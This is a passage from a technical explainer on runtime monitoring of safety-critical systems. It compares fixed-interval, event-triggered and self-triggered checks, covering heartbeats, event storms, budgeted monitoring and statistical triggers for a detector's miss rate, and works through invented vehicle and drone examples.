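With a loose connector, a minute of passed checks almost certainly hides a dropout. A true/false verdict would be the same for both connectors.

Stoller and colleagues tested their method on a simulated Mars rover. The rule required every command sent to an instrument to be followed by a report of success, with no report of failure in between. They generated 200 records of the rover's operation, used half of them to learn the model, and hid 47% of the events in the other half. They then compared the predicted probabilities that the rule was obeyed with the share of records that had obeyed it. The average difference was about 2 percentage points, compared with 31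 when they ignored the gaps.

The test was easier than real operation would be. The records came from a simulator, and the algorithm received the number of events in each gap and the command each missing event belonged to. The model was trained on complete records of the same system, so it would no longer match a vehicle whose software or surroundings had since changed.

The gaps are meant to save computing time, but according to Bartocci and Grosu, the exact calculation often took more than ten times as much computation as monitoring the events themselves. Looking up results calculated in advance is much faster, but the tables can take up a lot of memory. Another version follows a limited number of simulated possibilities, which engineers can increase for accuracy or reduce for speed. The monitor can also inspect part of the program's state at the end of each gap, which takes little computation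 and rules out many of the possibilities.

The most serious problem is that engineers may not know the probabilities. In the lidar example, changing one of them by a factor of 100 changes the calculated risk for a single gap by about the same factor. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses ranges learned from simulations for the probabilities of moving between states. The monitor reports the highest risk possible within those ranges. If the chance of a dropout per step were known only to be between 0.01% and 1%, the lidar monitor would report a risk of 6.9%. An operator who inspects the lidar whenever the reported risk exceeds 5% would also send many vehicles with sound connectors to the workshop.

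This estimate is never lower than the one the monitor would make with the true probabilities, as long as those lie within the learned ranges. They may fall outside those ranges on streets or in weather that the simulations didn't include. Skurka and colleagues also assume that engineers know all the system's states and the possible transitions between them. A model whose only states are "working" and "dropped out" assigns no probability to a lidar that keeps resending an old scan.

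## Checking when something changes

Event-triggered checking can also fail when a lidar keeps resending an old scan, because the repeated scans contain no change to trigger a check. When events do reach the monitor, however, this method avoids most of the unnecessary checks of a fixed schedule and can catch short violations that fall between scheduled checks.

### From an event to a verdict

The simplest trigger for a check is the arrival of a new message. In the invented vehicle, the lidar sends a status message, and a program evaluates the rule for G3 and updates G3 and G1. If the lidar sends a message after each of its 20 scans a second, the program is in effect checking continuously. Checking on arrival saves computation only if messages arrive less often than scheduled checks would run.

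Another kind of event is a change in a value by at least a set amount. A small program next to the sensor compares each reading with the last value it sent, and sends the new reading only if the difference reaches a limit. Suppose the limit is 5,000 lidar points and the last report was 90,000 (invented figures). The program sends nothing more until the count reaches 85,000 or 95,000. The receiver's copy can therefore be wrong by almost 5,000, so a rule that requires at least 60,000 points has to reject any report below 65,000.

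A reconfiguration, such as a new sensor or new software, changes which evidence applies. When new detector software loads, the version monitor reports it, and a program finds the elements of the argument that depend on the version. Here, A2 depends on it directly and G2 depends on it through A2. The program marks the old test results as invalid. It then either selects a module that engineers approved in advance for the new version or keeps the vehicle in the depot until engineers supply new results.

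For all these events, the worst-case detection delay is the time to notice the event, deliver the message, finish any re-checks already waiting and evaluate the claim. If the next lidar scan comes within 0.05 seconds, delivery takes 0.02 seconds, evaluation takes 0.05 seconds and no other re-checks are waiting, the delay is at most 0.12 seconds. The fixed-interval lidar check took up to 0.35 seconds.

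### The factor of three

The classic argument for event triggering comes from *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Bernhardsson and Åström, 1999). They studied a controller that pushes a randomly drifting quantity back to zero, but the same mathematics applies to a remote copy of a measurement.

Suppose the invented vehicle constantly measures a camera's alignment, and the operator's server stores the last value the vehicle sent. The alignment follows a random walk, in which each small movement is equally likely to go either way. The error is the difference between the true value and the server's copy, so each message resets it to zero. Between messages, the squared error grows by an average of 1 unit per hour.

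If the vehicle sends a message every h hours:

1. The mean squared error is t when t hours have passed since the last message.
2. It rises steadily from 0 to h, so its average is h/2.

If the vehicle instead sends a message whenever the error reaches d in either direction:

1. The squared error at that moment is exactly d². As it grows by 1 per hour on average, the mean time between messages is d² hours.
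2. The error starts from zero after each message and never exceeds d. Its probability density is a triangle, highest at zero and falling in a straight line to nothing at d and −d: f(x) = (d − |x|)/d².
3. The average of x² over this triangle is d²/6.

Both policies send the same number of messages on average if h = d². The mean squared error is then h/2 on the fixed schedule and h/6 with the threshold, one third as much. With a threshold of 2, for example, the vehicle sends a message every 4 hours on average and the mean squared error is 0.67, compared with 2 for a message exactly every 4 hours. On the fixed schedule, the vehicle sends some messages when the error is still tiny, and at other times lets a large error grow until the next message is due.

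Bernhardsson and Åström also report a factor of 4.7 against an ordinary periodic controller, which holds its command constant between samples. Part of that advantage comes from the instant reset, and the factor is 3 when both policies use it.

*On minimum-variance event-triggered control* extends the result to noisy measurements. It also proves that for a single random-walk quantity, no other event-triggered controller with the same average sampling rate does better.

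### How special the result is

The factor of three depends on the error following a random walk. If the camera slipped at a constant speed, the error would reach the threshold at regular intervals, and both policies would send the same messages. The factor also falls as the number of quantities rises. The same calculation gives 2 for a point that wanders equally in all directions on a plane, with a circular threshold, and 1.67 in three dimensions. But Bernhardsson and Åström found a larger advantage for unstable systems, in which errors grow faster as they get bigger, especially when samples are far apart.

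The calculation also assumes that the vehicle watches the error constantly. A digital system has to poll it, meaning that it reads the value at short intervals and acts only if the value has passed the threshold. According to Bernhardsson and Åström, this raises the mean squared error to

d² × (1/6 + 5/6 × a/(a + d²))

where a is the time between polls. In the example with a threshold of 2, polling every 2.4 minutes raises the error by about 5%, while polling every 24 minutes raises it by about 45%. Event triggering therefore saves messages and evaluations, but the sensor has to work as hard as before.

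A trigger that works well for one vehicle may lose its advantage over a fixed schedule when several vehicles coordinate. In *Time- versus event-triggered consensus of a single-integrator multi-agent system*, Meister, Aurzada and colleagues (2023) analysed a deliberately simple model of agents that drift at random and try to stay together. Under the triggered scheme, each agent sends a message when its own drift reaches a threshold. Beyond a certain number of agents, a fixed schedule with the same average number of messages kept the group closer together, even though no message was lost or late.

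Mean squared error is also an indirect measure of safety. The threshold keeps the error from ever exceeding d as long as messages arrive immediately, which is more useful for a safety argument. A fixed schedule doesn't limit the error this way, because a random walk can move any distance before the next message.

### Measured overhead

In *Time-triggered Runtime Verification*, Bonakdarpour and colleagues measured how much a monitor slows down the program it watches, something random-walk theory does not show. They took a suite of small benchmark programs for real-time systems, ran each program's main function 500 times on a microcontroller board, and monitored its two most heavily used variables. The event-triggered monitor interrupted the program whenever either variable changed. The fixed-interval monitor used the longest period that could not miss a change.

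The event-triggered load was uneven. In the program bs, the monitor did not run for about 500 microseconds, because that part of the program changed neither variable. In a sorting program, the interruptions also varied in length, since reading a whole array takes longer than reading one number. The fixed-interval monitor read the same variables at every sample, so its interruptions were regular and engineers could plan for them.

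Sampling at fixed intervals made programs slower. In a program called minver, the fixed-interval monitor took 209,213 samples when nothing had changed, or 0.7 for every real change. The program took 1.33 times as long to run as it did with the event-triggered monitor.

The history buffer, in which the program saves changes for the monitor to read later, reversed the result in some programs. It let the monitor sample 50 or 100 times less often, and no sample was wasted. In a square-root program, the number of interruptions fell by 93%. That program and two others ran faster than with the event-triggered monitor, because most of the overhead of an interruption comes from stopping and restarting the program. However, two programs still ran more slowly when the monitor sampled 50 times less often, and in another the saves bunched together and made the load less even than with event triggering.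 Bonakdarpour and colleagues measured only the overhead of reading the variables, so evaluating the rules would add more.

On a larger processor, Horstmann, Hoffmann and Fröhlich (2021), in *Performance Monitoring Features in EPOS*, found much smaller costs. They ran computer vision and other tasks on a four-core processor for 30 seconds at a time and compared three ways of reading its performance counters:

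- Periodic monitoring interrupts the processor 100 times a second.
- Execution-flow monitoring takes a reading when the operating system reaches certain points in its work, provided that 10 milliseconds have passed since the last reading.
- Job-based monitoring reads the counters whenever the processor switches tasks, and stores one record when a job ends.

| Approach | Records in 30 s | Average time per reading | Memory | Average impact on the system |
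|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 9,000 | 6 µs | 984.4 KB | 0.12% |
| Execution-flow | 9,000 | 5 µs | 984.4 KB | 0.29% |
| Job-based | 360 | 3 µs | 39.7 KB | −0.15% |

Job-based monitoring seems to have the lowest overhead, but it stored only one record for every 25 that the other approaches stored. Its measured impact was negative, meaning that tasks took slightly less time with monitoring than without. Horstmann and colleagues attribute this partly to the interruptions, which reduced the time that tasks spent competing for shared memory. Side effects of this size make it impossible to tell from the averages which approach has the lowest overhead. Storing fewer records also loses detail, since one record per job may show that something went wrong but not when.

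### Two monitors on NASA's Troupe rovers

NASA's Troupe project, in which a fleet of rovers maps its surroundings together, uses event-triggered and fixed-interval monitors on the same rover. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, by Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, describes how the monitors support the rovers' safety case. A rover with a wrong estimate of its position may hit an obstacle or get stuck. The safety case used an initial estimate that each of two safeguards would stop 99% of large position errors before they reached the filter that smooths the position estimate.

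A reading travels from the rover to the ground as follows:

1. The positioning program publishes a message on a software bus that all the rover's programs share.
2. A monitor generated with a tool called Copilot re-evaluates its rules as soon as the data arrive. One rule looks for impossible changes of position.
3. A second monitor, R2U2, runs once a second whether or not anything has changed. Some of its rules cover longer periods, such as whether the rover has been stationary for five seconds.
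4. Another program sends the results by telemetry to the ground station.
5. The ground station evaluates and displays the assurance measures, such as the number of position errors detected.

In one test, the team left a rover on a table for a minute, then moved it around and took it off the table. Copilot's count of violations rose when the position and speed estimates became unreasonable. R2U2's longer rules filtered out brief false alarms but increased the delay. After the rover stops, R2U2 needs five seconds of evidence and may then wait up to another second for its next run, so the report that the rover is stationary may take six seconds, plus telemetry time, to reach the ground station.

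If the positioning program crashes, Copilot receives no data to trigger a check of the rover's position, but R2U2 still runs every second and can check how often the program publishes.

The ground station holds the assurance measures, but Sljivo and colleagues leave connecting them directly to the safety case for future work. Someone on the ground must therefore notice when a measure worsens and update the argument. A count of detected errors cannot confirm the 99% estimate by itself, because it leaves out the errors that both safeguards missed.

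### Lost messages and heartbeats

Communication can take much longer than the re-check itself. Bartocci (2013), in *Sampling-based Decentralized Monitoring for Networked Embedded Systems*, connected four microcontrollers that run a heater and a fan. In each round, every microcontroller reads its sensors, sends the values that have changed and evaluates a safety rule. In the worst case, the messages take 0.585 seconds and evaluating the rule takes 0.032 seconds. The timetable must allow for the full 0.585 seconds because every value might change in the same round. Sending only changes can reduce average traffic, but it does not let these microcontrollers check more often.

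Sending only changes also makes losing a message more serious. On a fixed schedule, the next message replaces the lost one. With event triggering, if the network loses the message that the lidar has failed, the program that evaluates G3 keeps its old verdict, because a lost message looks the same as no change.

Blind, in *Trading loss against delay in Networked Control Systems*, gives formulas for the effect on a random walk. If T is the average time between messages and p is the probability of losing one, the mean squared error is

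- fixed schedule: T/2 + Tp/(1 − p)
- threshold: T/6 + Tp/(1 − p)

A delivery delay adds the same amount to both errors. If the network loses 20% of messages, the errors are 0.75T and 0.42T, so the threshold's advantage falls from a factor of 3 to 1.8.

Event-triggered messages may also get lost more often, because vehicles that send at unpredictable times can interfere with each other's transmissions. If the fixed-schedule messages have reserved time slots and all arrive, these formulas imply that the threshold policy is worse than the fixed schedule once it loses more than 25% of its messages.

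A heartbeat distinguishes a quiet sender from a dead one. Suppose the invented lidar sends a heartbeat every 0.1 seconds and delivery takes between 0 and 0.02 seconds. If the receiver has to tolerate one lost heartbeat, it must wait through 0.22 seconds of silence before reporting a fault. The lidar may fail immediately after sending a heartbeat that takes 0.02 seconds to arrive, so the worst-case delay is 0.24 seconds, plus the evaluation time. In general, if the heartbeat interval is P, the longest delivery time is J and the receiver tolerates k losses in a row:

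- silence limit = (k + 1) × P + J
- worst-case detection delay = silence limit + J + evaluation time

In the earlier low-sun example, the vehicle has 1.0 second before it could hit someone, and needs 0.05 seconds for evaluation and 0.6 for braking. In the worst case, it stops after 0.89 seconds with one tolerated loss, 0.99 with two, and 1.09 with three, which is too late.

A maximum silent time is a version of a heartbeat that sends fewer messages. The sender restarts a timer with every message and sends an extra one only if the timer runs out, which rarely happens when changes are frequent. The worst-case delay is the same as above, with the maximum silent time in place of P.

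If each heartbeat carries the current value, the next heartbeat after a lost report of a change corrects the receiver's copy. A heartbeat that shows only that the sender is running would not reveal the loss. In the example, this correction adds a delay of at most 0.1 seconds, or 0.2 if the network also loses that heartbeat. The program that evaluates the trigger should send the heartbeats itself, because a separate program might keep sending them after the trigger program has frozen. If each heartbeat also includes the time when the lidar measured its latest scan, the receiver can detect a lidar that keeps resending an old scan.

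Heartbeat messages can cancel out the savings from event triggering. Ten heartbeats a second add up to 360,000 in a ten-hour day, three times the number of fixed-interval lidar checks in the earlier example. For an urgent claim such as G3, event triggering may therefore reduce the number of evaluations but not the number of messages. For slow changes such as camera alignment, one heartbeat a day may be enough.

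### Event storms and rapid switching

An event storm is a burst of events produced by a single fault. Suppose a dip in the invented vehicle's power supply makes 12 sensors report a change at once, and each report starts a re-check that takes 0.05 seconds. If the re-checks run one at a time, the last verdict arrives after 0.6 seconds. If that verdict concerns the lidar and the vehicle then needs 0.6 seconds to brake, it misses its one-second limit. The vehicle could avoid this delay by collecting the reports and re-checking G1 once, or by evaluating the most urgent claims first.

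Engineers also need to know how much computing time to reserve. Henningsson and Cervin (2006) explain in *Event-Based Control over Networks* that scheduling theory calculates this by dividing the longest time an activity takes by the shortest time between its events. Under the threshold rule for a random walk, events can be arbitrarily close together, so no amount of reserved capacity would be enough. Requiring a minimum time between events solves this problem.

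If event-triggered checks must be at least 0.3 seconds apart, engineers have to reserve as much computing time for them as for a fixed-interval check every 0.3 seconds. The event-triggered checks usually use less, but engineers can give the unused time only to work that can wait. The monitor must also store any event that occurs during the 0.3-second wait and handle it afterwards, or it may miss a violation.

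Henningsson and Cervin calculated, for a random walk, how a threshold policy with this minimum spacing between events compares with a fixed schedule whose period equals the spacing. The threshold policy had about 20% less mean squared error and about 60% more time between events on average. When they tuned it to have the same error as the fixed schedule, it needed 64% fewer events. However, if the drift is much stronger than the designers expected, an event is due almost every time the minimum spacing ends, and the policy effectively becomes a fixed schedule.

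A value that hovers around a threshold also causes problems. If the lidar returns between 59,500 and 60,500 points per scan and the limit is 60,000, G3 may switch between true and false several times a second, and the vehicle may keep slowing down and speeding up. Separate thresholds for failure and recovery, known as hysteresis, prevent this. A minimum evidence window also prevents it by requiring the violation to last for a set time before the program reports it.

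| Remedy | Invented setting | Longest extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum spacing | 0.1 s between re-checks | 0.1 s |
| Separate thresholds | G3 fails below 60,000 points and recovers above 65,000 | None for detection, but recovery takes longer |
| Minimum evidence window | Count below 60,000 for 0.15 s | 0.15 s, and shorter violations go unreported |

Separate thresholds delay detection if engineers create the gap between them by lowering the failure threshold. If dirt on the lidar removes 1,000 points a minute, lowering the threshold from 60,000 to 55,000 points delays detection by five minutes.

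The delays also add up. In the low-sun example, waiting for the next scan takes up to 0.05 seconds, the evidence window 0.15, the minimum spacing 0.1, the evaluation 0.05 and braking 0.6. The total is 0.95 seconds, which leaves only 0.05 for delivering the message.

### Combining events with a fixed schedule

Some monitors switch between sampling on a fixed schedule and responding to events. *Reducing Monitoring Overhead by Integrating Event- and Time-triggered Techniques* (Wu, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) describes this approach, which aims to avoid both the wasted samples of a fixed schedule and the frequent interruptions of an event-triggered monitor when many changes occur together. According to Horstmann and colleagues, the method chooses where to switch using the program's control-flow graph and the overhead of handling an event, taking a sample and changing mode. They object that such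 graphs are difficult to produce for complex multicore systems. Their own execution-flow monitoring needs no graph, but it cannot guarantee exactly when the next reading will come.

*Runtime Monitoring of Cyber-physical Systems under Timing and Memory Constraints*, by Medhat, Bonakdarpour and colleagues, describes a monitor that stores events in a buffer and processes them in batches. A controller adjusts the time between batches to the recent rate of events, while varying it as little as possible. If the buffer is about to overflow, the monitor runs early so that no event is lost. A maximum time between batches limits the detection delay. In a test on car engine data, two monitors shared their buffer space, so that one could use the other's spare memory during a burst of events. Medhat and colleagues report that this made the monitors' timing up to 40% more predictable than with a basic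 event-triggered approach.

A simpler combination adds an infrequent fixed-interval check as a backup. In the invented vehicle, the arrival of new detector software immediately triggers a re-check of G2. The vehicle also compares its software version with the approved one every morning. If the update program fails to report a new version, A2 can be false for up to a day before the vehicle detects it. If a day is too long, the vehicle can compare the versions before every journey.

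## Monitors that schedule their own next check

A drone hovering in the middle of its permitted airspace needs fewer checks than one flying along the edge. Self-triggered monitors therefore calculate how long to wait before each check from how far the system is from breaking a rule.

### The time to the limit

Suppose a drone is 6 metres inside a geofence, a virtual boundary it must not cross. Its top speed is 4 metres a second, and it needs 0.5 seconds from the start of a check to come to a stop (all figures for this drone are invented).

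1. Flying straight at the geofence at top speed, the drone would reach it in 6/4 = 1.5 seconds.
2. The response takes up the last 0.5 seconds.
3. The next check is therefore due within 1.0 second.

For a margin m, a top speed v and a response time R, the formula is

longest wait = m/v − R

The drone rarely flies straight at the geofence at top speed, so it usually still has some margin at the next check. If it is then 5 metres away, the next wait is 0.75 seconds. At 2 metres the wait is zero, and the drone has to respond at once. Engineers need to set a minimum interval, because the waits could otherwise become too short for the processor. With a minimum of 0.1 seconds, the drone has to respond whenever its margin is below 4 × (0.1 + 0.5) = 2.4 metres.

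A fixed schedule of one check every 0.1 seconds would need the same 2.4-metre buffer. But if the drone is 40 metres from the geofence, the self-triggered monitor can wait 9.5 seconds, during which the fixed schedule would run 95 checks. A fixed schedule of one check per second would also reduce the number of checks, but the drone would then have to turn back 6 metres from the geofence.

Possible measurement error shortens the wait before the next check. If the position reading could be wrong by 1 metre, the drone may be only 5 metres from the geofence, and the wait falls from 1.0 to 0.75 seconds. Knowing more about the drone's movement can lengthen the wait. Suppose the drone is hovering and can accelerate at no more than 2 metres per second squared. It needs 2 seconds to reach top speed, covering 4 metres, and then flies the last 2 metres in 0.5 seconds. The monitor can then schedule its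 next check 2.0 seconds later, but only if the speed reading and the acceleration limit are correct.

Ghosh and André automate this calculation for systems with more complicated motion. After each reading, software uses a bounding model, as in the earlier example of two vehicles driving close together, to compute every state the system could have reached at each successive time step. It takes the next reading at the first step where any of those states is unsafe. If the readings are accurate, this method catches every violation that a reading at every step would catch, but it can miss a violation between two steps.

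The scheduling rule is designed for a monitor that only observes, so it reserves no time for a response. It would check the example drone after 1.5 seconds, when the drone might already be at the geofence. To prevent the violation, an operator has to subtract the response time from that interval.

In the hypothetical vehicle's safety argument, the method suits the map boundary in G4 but not the lidar in G3. The lidar can fail at any moment, so no wait between checks is safe.

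### Rules with several stages

In *Sleep When Everything Looks Fine*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a self-triggered monitor for rules that require a system to complete several tasks in set periods. They write these rules in signal temporal logic, a logic for specifying what measured quantities must do within given time windows. In one simulation, a drone must visit two altitude bands in the first 20 time steps. Later it must stay within a third band until it reaches the altitude where it collects air data.

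The monitor needs a model that calculates the drone's next state from its current state and its control command, and it needs limits on those commands. Before the flight, software works out the "feasible sets". For each time step and each combination of unfinished tasks, a feasible set contains every state from which the drone can still finish. During the flight, the monitor repeats these steps:

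1. It reads the drone's altitude and speed. If this state is outside the feasible set, it reports a violation and stops.
2. Otherwise, it predicts every state the drone could reach at each later time step, and which tasks the drone could have completed on the way.
3. It finds the first step at which any predicted state is outside its feasible set. The next reading can be no later than this.
4. It checks whether a reading at that step would settle which tasks are complete. If the drone could have entered an altitude band and left again, one altitude reading may not show whether it did. The monitor then chooses the latest earlier step at which a reading would settle the matter.

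In one run, the monitor took a reading at step 27. Every state it predicted up to step 34 was feasible, but some of those for step 35 were not, so it took the next reading at step 35.

Wang and colleagues prove that the monitor reports a violation if and only if no sequence of commands could still complete the task. The report can come long before a deadline passes, but it may come too late for a safety rule. If the rule forbids hitting an obstacle, the monitor raises the alarm only once a collision is unavoidable. Engineers can leave time for a response by making the forbidden area in the rule larger than the obstacle.

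In another simulation, a spacecraft approached a second one while avoiding debris. The self-triggered monitor took 16 readings, 60% fewer than the 40 taken by a monitor that took one every half minute, but this saving comes from a single run. After the reading at step 18, for example, the self-triggered monitor needed another at step 20, because the spacecraft could have reached the debris by then. The proof assumes exact readings and a correct model.

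### Sharing bandwidth between sensors

When several sensors share a slow connection, a monitor has to choose which of them to read. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Scheerer (2025), in *Active Monitoring with RTLola*, added this choice to RTLola, a language for writing monitors that process streams of sensor data. The OBD-II diagnostic port in modern cars suits this kind of monitoring because it supplies a sensor's value only on request.

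Engineers give each rule a priority that can change with the latest readings, and each input a deadline. A scheduler requests the inputs with the highest priority first, and breaks ties by choosing the input that has gone unread longest. Inputs past their deadline go ahead of all others. Without deadlines, high-priority inputs could use all the bandwidth, and the scheduler might never read the rest.

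Baumeister and colleagues tested the scheduler on a simulated drone that collects barometer data in restricted airspace. Every half second, the scheduler could request two of four inputs: GPS position, altitude and two barometers. Position had low priority while the drone was within half the permitted distance from its starting point, medium priority up to three quarters, and high priority beyond that. Altitude's priority rose at the same fractions of the altitude limit. The barometers always had medium priority, and every input had a 3-second deadline.

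Over ten flights, they compared this monitor with others that read all four inputs at a fixed rate. The scheduled monitor used 4 values a second and detected violations as early as a 2 Hz monitor, which read each input twice a second and so used 8. It also detected them significantly earlier than a 1 Hz monitor, which used the same bandwidth as the scheduled one. This is probably because the scheduler can request the critical input every half second near a limit, as often as the 2 Hz monitor does.

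Baumeister and colleagues measured each delay from when the first monitor detected the violation, so if every monitor were 0.4 seconds late, the recorded delay would be zero. The results show which monitor was faster, but not the full detection delay that a safety argument needs. The researchers leave testing in the real world and measuring the overhead of requesting each reading to future work.

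The priorities also do not depend on speed. At 4 metres per second, the example drone could fly 12 metres in the 3 seconds before a deadline expires. Under the time-to-limit formula, a low priority is safe only if the drone is at least 4 × 3.5 = 14 metres from the geofence, which allows for the 3-second wait and a 0.5-second response.

Deadlines on less important inputs can delay urgent readings. If the simulated drone is close to both its limits, position and altitude use both requests until the barometers become overdue. The monitor then reads the barometers first, which may delay the position and altitude readings by another half second. Engineers could avoid this by setting deadlines only for the inputs that safety depends on.

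### Monitoring within a computing budget

Other monitors limit how much computing time they use. In the method of Huang, Seyster and colleagues, in *Software Monitoring with Controllable Overhead*, the user sets a target, such as 10% extra running time. After each event, a controller switches monitoring off for just long enough to meet it. If the monitor waited a time w for the event, took a time p to process it and may use a share s of the total running time, then

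pause = p/s − (w + p)

As an invented example, suppose a monitor takes 1 millisecond to process an event and may use 10% of the running time. It can then process one event every 10 milliseconds. If the event arrived after a wait of 4 milliseconds, the monitor pauses for 10 − (4 + 1) = 5 milliseconds. If it arrived after 12 milliseconds, the result is negative, so the monitor doesn't pause.

Huang and colleagues used this method to find the highest and lowest values of variables in a program. With a target overhead of 10%, the results were typically at least 90% accurate. Gaps in monitoring do little harm in this task because successive values of a variable are often close together, but a safety monitor may have only one chance to catch a violation, such as a vehicle unlocking its doors while moving. The pauses are also longest when events arrive fastest, which may be when something has gone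 wrong.

In *Software Runtime Monitoring with Adaptive Sampling Rate*, Mertz and Nunes (2023) also reduce monitoring when a program is busy. They choose which requests to record so that the sample has the same mix as the whole workload. Such a sample is useful for studying performance, but a safety monitor needs to concentrate on the few cases most likely to end in a violation.

*Adaptive Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues, 2012) gives more of the monitoring budget to objects at higher risk of breaking a rule. It measures this risk as criticality, which is 1 divided by the expected number of steps before the object breaks a rule. An object expected to break a rule in 10 steps has a criticality of 0.1, while one expected to do so in 1,000 steps has a criticality of 0.001. The expected number of steps comes from a table prepared in advance, and hidden Markov state estimation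 fills the gaps in monitoring.

They tested the idea on a Linux file system. The rule was that a thread, one of several sequences of instructions running at the same time, must hold a lock before it uses certain shared data. The monitor observed a random share of function executions. In two of the three set-ups, the processor's debugging hardware also watched one object in each thread without gaps, chosen either at random or by criticality. Bartocci and colleagues then inserted an error and measured how often each set-up detected it:

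| Share of executions monitored | No hardware watch | Object chosen at random | Object chosen by criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.0% | 57.4% | 50.1% |
| 75% | 31.2% | 69.3% | 79.4% |
| 85% | 34.1% | 72.3% | 85.1% |

Most threads had only two objects to choose from, so a random choice was right about half the time. Choosing by criticality did better than random choice at the two higher sampling rates but worse at 50%, possibly because larger gaps between samples made the risk estimates less reliable. Bartocci and colleagues plan to improve the criticality measure for low sampling rates.

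More monitoring also led to more false alarms. In runs without an error, the monitor that chose by criticality raised an average of 12 false alarms at 50% sampling, 17 at 75% and 5,449 at 85%. The other two set-ups showed a similar jump at 85%, and Bartocci and colleagues had not yet found the cause.

If a risk-based monitor underestimates an object's risk, it collects less data about that object, so the estimate may stay wrong. A deadline like those in RTLola forces an occasional reading even when the estimated risk is low.

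### When the wait is too long

A self-triggered monitor is reliable only if the limits in its calculation hold. Suppose a tailwind of 3 metres a second raises the example drone's top speed over the ground from 4 to 7 metres a second. From 6 metres away, the drone could reach the geofence in 0.86 seconds, before the check at 1.0 second. It could be 1 metre outside at the check and 4.5 metres outside by the end of the response.

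The error grows with the length of the wait. When the drone is 40 metres from the geofence, the monitor waits 9.5 seconds, and the drone could end up 30 metres outside. With a fixed check every 0.1 seconds and a 2.4-metre buffer, the same wind could still push the drone outside the geofence, but only by 1.8 metres.

Engineers can reduce the danger by setting a maximum wait between checks. A 1-second maximum limits the overshoot in this wind to 4.5 metres from any starting distance, but the drone 40 metres away then needs a check every second instead of every 9.5 seconds. Wang and colleagues' monitor also has a maximum wait, which the designer chooses.

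Using 7 metres a second in the calculation would prevent the overshoot in this wind, but it would shorten every wait. From 6 metres away, the longest wait would be 0.36 seconds, even on a calm day. With a wind sensor, the monitor can use the lower speed in calm weather and check immediately if the wind rises above a threshold. The monitor must then read the sensor frequently, so this saves resources only if reading the wind takes less energy or bandwidth than checking the position.

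The boundary can also move. If the authorities close part of the airspace while the monitor is waiting, the drone may be much nearer to it, or already outside. A new map should therefore cancel the current wait and trigger a check. The monitor should also send heartbeats during long waits.

### What the scheduling costs

For the example drone, calculating the next wait takes one division and one subtraction. More detailed models require far more computation. Ghosh and André's software computes a set of possible states for every time step, so splitting the same wait into shorter steps adds computation. They report that gaps of around 500 steps are easy to handle, and suggest simplifying the sets for longer gaps.

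Whether this effort is worthwhile depends on how many resources a reading uses. In the spacecraft example, the self-triggered monitor avoided 24 readings but had to schedule the 16 it took. If readings and scheduling draw on the same energy supply, the monitor saves energy only if scheduling a reading uses less than 24/16 = 1.5 times the energy of taking it. Switching on a radar may use much more energy than scheduling does, while reading a number already in memory uses almost none.

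Measuring time can itself slow a program down. Huang and colleagues' first version read the processor's clock whenever it made a decision, and the program took 23% longer to run even with all monitoring switched off. They then had a separate thread read the clock periodically and store the time in memory, where the controller could look it up quickly. This made the time less precise but cut the basic overhead to between 1% and 4%.

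### Learned and uncertain models

For many systems, engineers do not have an exact model or a firm speed limit. *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring* (Udupa and Fu, 2026) uses a probabilistic model to choose which sensor to query. The monitor predicts whether the system will fail within the next k time steps. The method learns a query policy that minimizes uncertainty about this prediction while limiting the penalty for switching between sensors.

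Udupa and Fu measure uncertainty as entropy. If failure and safety are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. If the probability of failure is 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits, so little uncertainty remains for another query to reduce. They report that in a simulated congestion game, this approach reduced prediction errors and brought the monitor closer to one with perfect information.

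The entropy is the same for a 99% chance of failure as for a 1% chance. This works for choosing queries, because the prediction is equally certain in both cases, but the monitor needs a separate rule for raising an alarm. The calculation also relies on the model's probabilities, so if the model assigns a real danger a probability of almost zero, the monitor is unlikely to query the sensor that would reveal it.

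Research on safe control offers another way to get the limits that self-triggered checking needs. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) trains a neural network to predict how a system moves. It then adds margins using conformal prediction, a statistical method that bases them on the size of the model's past errors. The paper uses the resulting range of possible positions to train a controller, but a monitor could use it in place of a fixed top speed.

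Such margins hold only with a chosen probability, so they can fail. If each wait had a 99% chance of staying within its margin, about 10 in 1,000 waits could exceed it. A drone that makes thousands of checks a day would therefore exceed its margins regularly, though not every case would end in a violation.

A learned model may also be wrong outside the conditions in its training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026), another paper on control, handles this by defining a "certain set" of states and actions where it assumes the model's average predictions are correct. A self-triggered monitor could wait longer between checks only while every predicted state stayed inside such a set, and otherwise check at a short fixed interval. Strong wind might take the example drone outside the set, and the monitor would then go back to checking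 every 0.1 seconds.

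## Statistical triggers and false alarms

Engineers can test G2, the claim that the pedestrian detector misses at most 5 pedestrians per 1,000 miles, only as miles and misses accumulate. A vehicle can't measure a miss rate from one camera frame the way a drone can measure its distance from a geofence at any moment. The number of misses also varies by chance, so if the trigger is too sensitive, engineers investigate false alarms, and if it isn't sensitive enough, the vehicles drive a long way with a worse detector before anyone notices.

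### One window of 1,000 miles

Suppose the test drives had found 5 misses per 1,000 miles, the limit in G2, instead of the 3 used so far (both figures are invented). Hawkins and Ryan Conmy suggest a trigger 10% above the test result, which would then be 5.5 misses per 1,000 miles. If the operator applies it to a single window of 1,000 miles, six or more misses set it off.

If misses occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. With a mean of 5 per window, six or more misses occur by chance in about 38% of windows. The hypothetical fleet of 100 vehicles covers five windows a day, so it would produce about two false alarms daily.

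The operator could raise the trigger to 14 misses, which would cause a false alarm only about once in 1,400 windows. But if the true rate doubled to 10 misses per window, only 14% of windows would reach 14, and the alarm would take more than seven windows on average to go off.

Longer windows make small changes easier to detect, but detection takes longer. In the earlier example, the fleet recorded 170 misses in 50,000 miles, when the tested rate of 3 per 1,000 miles predicted 150. At that rate, chance alone would produce 170 or more misses about 6% of the time, so the excess was weak evidence until the engineers sorted the misses by street. Even with windows this long, the trigger detects a real 10% rise only about half the time.

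The practice of judging each window separately comes from industrial quality control. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace it to Walter Shewhart's work in the 1920s and 1930s. They explain that it is easy to implement but can be very slow to detect small changes, because it ignores all earlier observations.

### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

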